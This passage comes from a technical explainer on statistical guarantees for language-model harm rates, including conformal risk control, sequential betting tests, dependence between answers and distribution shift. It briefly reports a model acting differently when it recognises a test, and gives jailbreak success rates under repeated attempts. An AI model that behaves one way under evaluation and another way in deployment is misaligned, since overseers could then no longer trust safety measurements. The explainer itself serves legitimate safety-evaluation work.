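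Chittepu and colleagues applied HC-RLHF to Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. They first fine-tuned all three on the Alpaca dataset, then trained the reward and cost models on the same kind of preference data as Safe RLHF. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4o mini judged the HC-RLHF version of Llama more helpful than the Safe RLHF version 55 times and less helpful 30 times. It judged that version more harmless 46 times and less harmless 29 times. If the two were equally harmless, a difference in harmlessness at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

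The researchers also ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model, with 1,000 training examples each time. Every candidate passed the safety test and met the constraint on a large held-out set. Zero failures in 30 independent runs would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the guaranteed limit of 10%. The test never had to reject a candidate, so the experiment doesn't show that it catches unsafe ones. In single runs at five cost caps from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met every cap, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

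### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

When a candidate fails, the developer may be able to make it pass by adding a filter that withholds answers with cost scores above a threshold, which has to be chosen from data. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests, for each possible threshold, the hypothesis that the harm rate is above the cap. The developer can use only thresholds for which that hypothesis is rejected.

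Dividing δ by the number of thresholds is always valid, but testing the thresholds in a fixed order is often better. The developer starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. This procedure can accept an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The developer can choose among the accepted thresholds, even by comparing their performance on the same data.

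Suppose there are 20 thresholds and 3,000 test answers. Dividing δ by 20 lowers the allowed number of harmful answers from 20 to 15. A threshold with a 0.5% harm rate then passes 57% of the time, compared with 92% under fixed-order testing. Stricter thresholds can't release more harmful answers, so they pass whenever this one does. *Learn then Test* also works when stricter settings aren't always safer, although a good order is then harder to choose.

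Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee from the same kind of data. As described by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, the developer picks the least strict threshold for which

(harmful answers released in the sample + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ c.

By adding the extra 1, the developer assumes the next answer will be harmful. If the next answer were already known, the developer could choose the least strict threshold that keeps the average harm over all n + 1 answers within the cap c. Each of these answers is equally likely to be the next one, so the expected harm from the next answer at that threshold is at most c. The developer's actual threshold is at least as strict, so its expected harm is also at most c.

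This guarantee covers the average over repeated calibrations, not the threshold the developer deploys. With 1,000 answers and a 1% cap, the rule allows nine harmful answers, while *Learn then Test* allows four. If the scores have no ties and the cap forces the filter to withhold some harmful answers, the deployed threshold's true harm rate exceeds 1% in about 46% of calibrations. *Learn then Test* is the better choice for anyone who needs confidence in one deployed system.

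Recent work applies both methods to language models. *CARE* (2026) uses conformal risk control to limit hallucinations in medical summaries and *Learn then Test* to limit omissions. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate cap and threshold for each type of field in a model's calls to software tools. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters false claims from answers about images, shows why choosing among thresholds needs its own correction. When each threshold passes a separate test at a 10% limit, the guarantee for all of them together weakens to 17%.

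Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) use conformal risk control in *CORA* to decide which actions a phone assistant may take on its own. They claim that with a 1% cap, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. But their formula averages over all proposed actions, including those the system blocks. If the system carries out only a quarter of the proposed actions, up to 4% of the actions it takes could be harmful.

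The harm rate among released answers is harder to control because a stricter filter may raise it by removing mostly safe answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that conformal risk control can fail by an arbitrary amount in such cases. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to procedures whose output changes little when one data point is removed. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) controls the error rate among accepted answers, but only in the limit of large samples.

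*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses fixed-order testing for the share of released answers that are harmful, and calculates the minimum share of answers any filter must withhold to keep that rate under a cap. If 5% of all answers are harmful and the cap is 1%, even a perfect filter must withhold (5 − 1)/(100 − 1), or about 4%, of them. In the paper's experiments, on tasks such as finding names in text, error rates were often far above the target. Of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51, Bernstein's certified 72 and a method based on betting certified 80.

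### Repeated tests

When a candidate model fails, its developer will usually train another and test again. If ten candidates each have a harm rate of exactly 1%, and each is tested on 1,000 fresh answers, there is a 25% chance that at least one passes. Fresh data keep each test valid, but the chance of at least one error still grows with the number of attempts.

The developer can limit the risk of a false pass across repeated attempts by dividing δ among them. With ten attempts at 95% confidence overall, each test of 1,000 answers allows two harmful ones instead of four. A model with a harmful-answer rate of 0.5% then passes a given test 12% of the time instead of 44%.

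The developer can use the same safety set for all ten attempts if they learn only whether each candidate passed and stop at the first pass. Every result before the first pass is a failure, so the results can't affect what the next candidate is. The candidate set and the training procedure therefore determine all ten candidates in advance, and the union bound applies. If the developer reads the harmful answers and trains against them, the next candidate depends on the safety set and must be tested on a new one.

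Checking the results of one test as they arrive is also a form of repeated testing, and a sequential test allows it. The betting method, which Kotte also uses, starts with a wealth of 1. In a simple version for a 1% cap, each harmless answer multiplies the wealth by 0.995/0.99, and each harmful answer halves it. If the true rate is 1% or higher, the expected wealth never grows, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore check the wealth after every answer and release the model once the wealth reaches 20.

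A model with a harm rate of 0.5% passes after about 1,900 answers on average. One with a rate of 0.8% may never pass, because these multipliers suit a rate near 0.5%. Kotte's version adjusts the size of the bets based on the results so far.

### Dependent answers

The binomial bound assumes independent answers, but answers to the same prompt tend to fail together. Suppose the assistant always answers harmfully on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. A test of 100 prompts with ten answers each has a 13% chance of finding no harmful answers. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would then give an upper bound of 0.3%.

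The simplest remedy is to sample one answer per prompt. If the developer already has ten answers per prompt, the test can count prompts instead of answers, treating a prompt as harmful if any of its answers is harmful. If none of 100 prompts is harmful, the upper bound on the rate of harmful prompts is 3%. This bound is valid however closely the answers to a prompt are related.

Sessions in published audits can also be dependent. *Section 4a* (2026), an unofficial summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an audit with 2,300 sessions, two on each of about 1,150 scenarios. If both sessions on a scenario always have the same outcome, the audit provides only as much information as about 1,150 independent sessions. When an agent acts over many steps, neighbouring steps also tend to fail together, so *CORA* splits the calibration data into blocks of consecutive steps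 to reduce the dependence.

### Changes after release

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the prompts after release can weaken HC-RLHF's guarantee. If no input becomes more than w times as likely, the harm rate can rise by at most a factor of w, because each input's contribution to the average grows by at most that factor. For example, suppose a topic makes up 0.1% of test prompts, and the assistant answers half of them harmfully but is harmless elsewhere, so the harm rate is 0.05%. If the topic grows to 5% of traffic, w is about 50 and the harm rate becomes 2.5%.

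A developer who can set an upper limit on w in advance can test against a cap of c/w. For a 1% cap and w = 5, this requires 1,497 answers, none of them harmful. If the new distribution is known, the developer can instead weight each test input by how much more common it has become. *CORA* does this with the frequencies of phone apps but limits the weights for stability. The exact guarantee therefore no longer holds when an app's share has changed by more than the limit.

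Angelopoulos and colleagues also bound the effect of an arbitrary shift by adding up the total variation distances between the new input's distribution and each calibration input's distribution. Total variation is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a distance of 0.001 each, the sum is 1, so the bound is useless because a harm rate can't exceed 1 anyway. If the inputs are independent and the calibration inputs share one distribution, a direct argument adds the distance only once, which raises the bound on the expected harm rate by 0.1 percentage points.

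None of these corrections helps with inputs that never appeared in the test. The Decoder reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated graphical interfaces, Anthropic found some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only tests. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, that suppressing the model's internal signs of this recognition modestly increased some misaligned behaviour. The measured rate may therefore be too low even if the test prompts closely match real ones.

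Monitoring can detect such changes if people label a random sample of answers after release. The betting test can also check whether the harm rate has risen above 1%. The developer starts with a wealth of 1, doubles it after each harmful answer, multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 after each harmless one, and raises an alarm when it reaches 20. If the harm rate stays at or below 1%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the rate is 2% from the start, the alarm takes roughly 800 labelled answers on average. After a long safe period the wealth is very low, so the developer has to restart the monitor regularly and divide δ among the restarts. Users will also receive harmful answers before the alarm.

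Kotte tested thresholds calibrated on one dataset and applied to another whose error rate was above the target. The error rate among released answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. A monitor with labels for every answer, including withheld ones, correctly certified none of the 16.

Adjusting the threshold after each answer also failed in 14 cases. But the update as printed lowers the score required for release after too many errors, so it releases more answers when it should release fewer. If the experiments used this form, their results are weak evidence about adaptive methods in general. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses another adaptive method, conformal decision theory, which controls the long-run average risk without assumptions about the distribution of inputs, though the harm rate can still be high for some periods.

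### Users who search for failures

Some users deliberately try many prompts until one produces a harmful answer. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of producing one, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, even though the model meets a 1% cap per answer.

Repeated attacks on a model aren't independent. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The observed rates are lower, which suggests that some targets are much harder to break than others. For Claude Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface and no added safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% with 200. Adding safeguards lowered the latter rate to 57.1%.

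A developer can bound this risk directly by treating a whole search as one trial, which counts as harmful if any attempt succeeds. To certify that fewer than 1% of 100-attempt searches succeed, the developer would need to run 299 independent searches, or 29,900 attempts, without a success. The guarantee covers only the search methods used in the test, not better ones that attackers invent after release.
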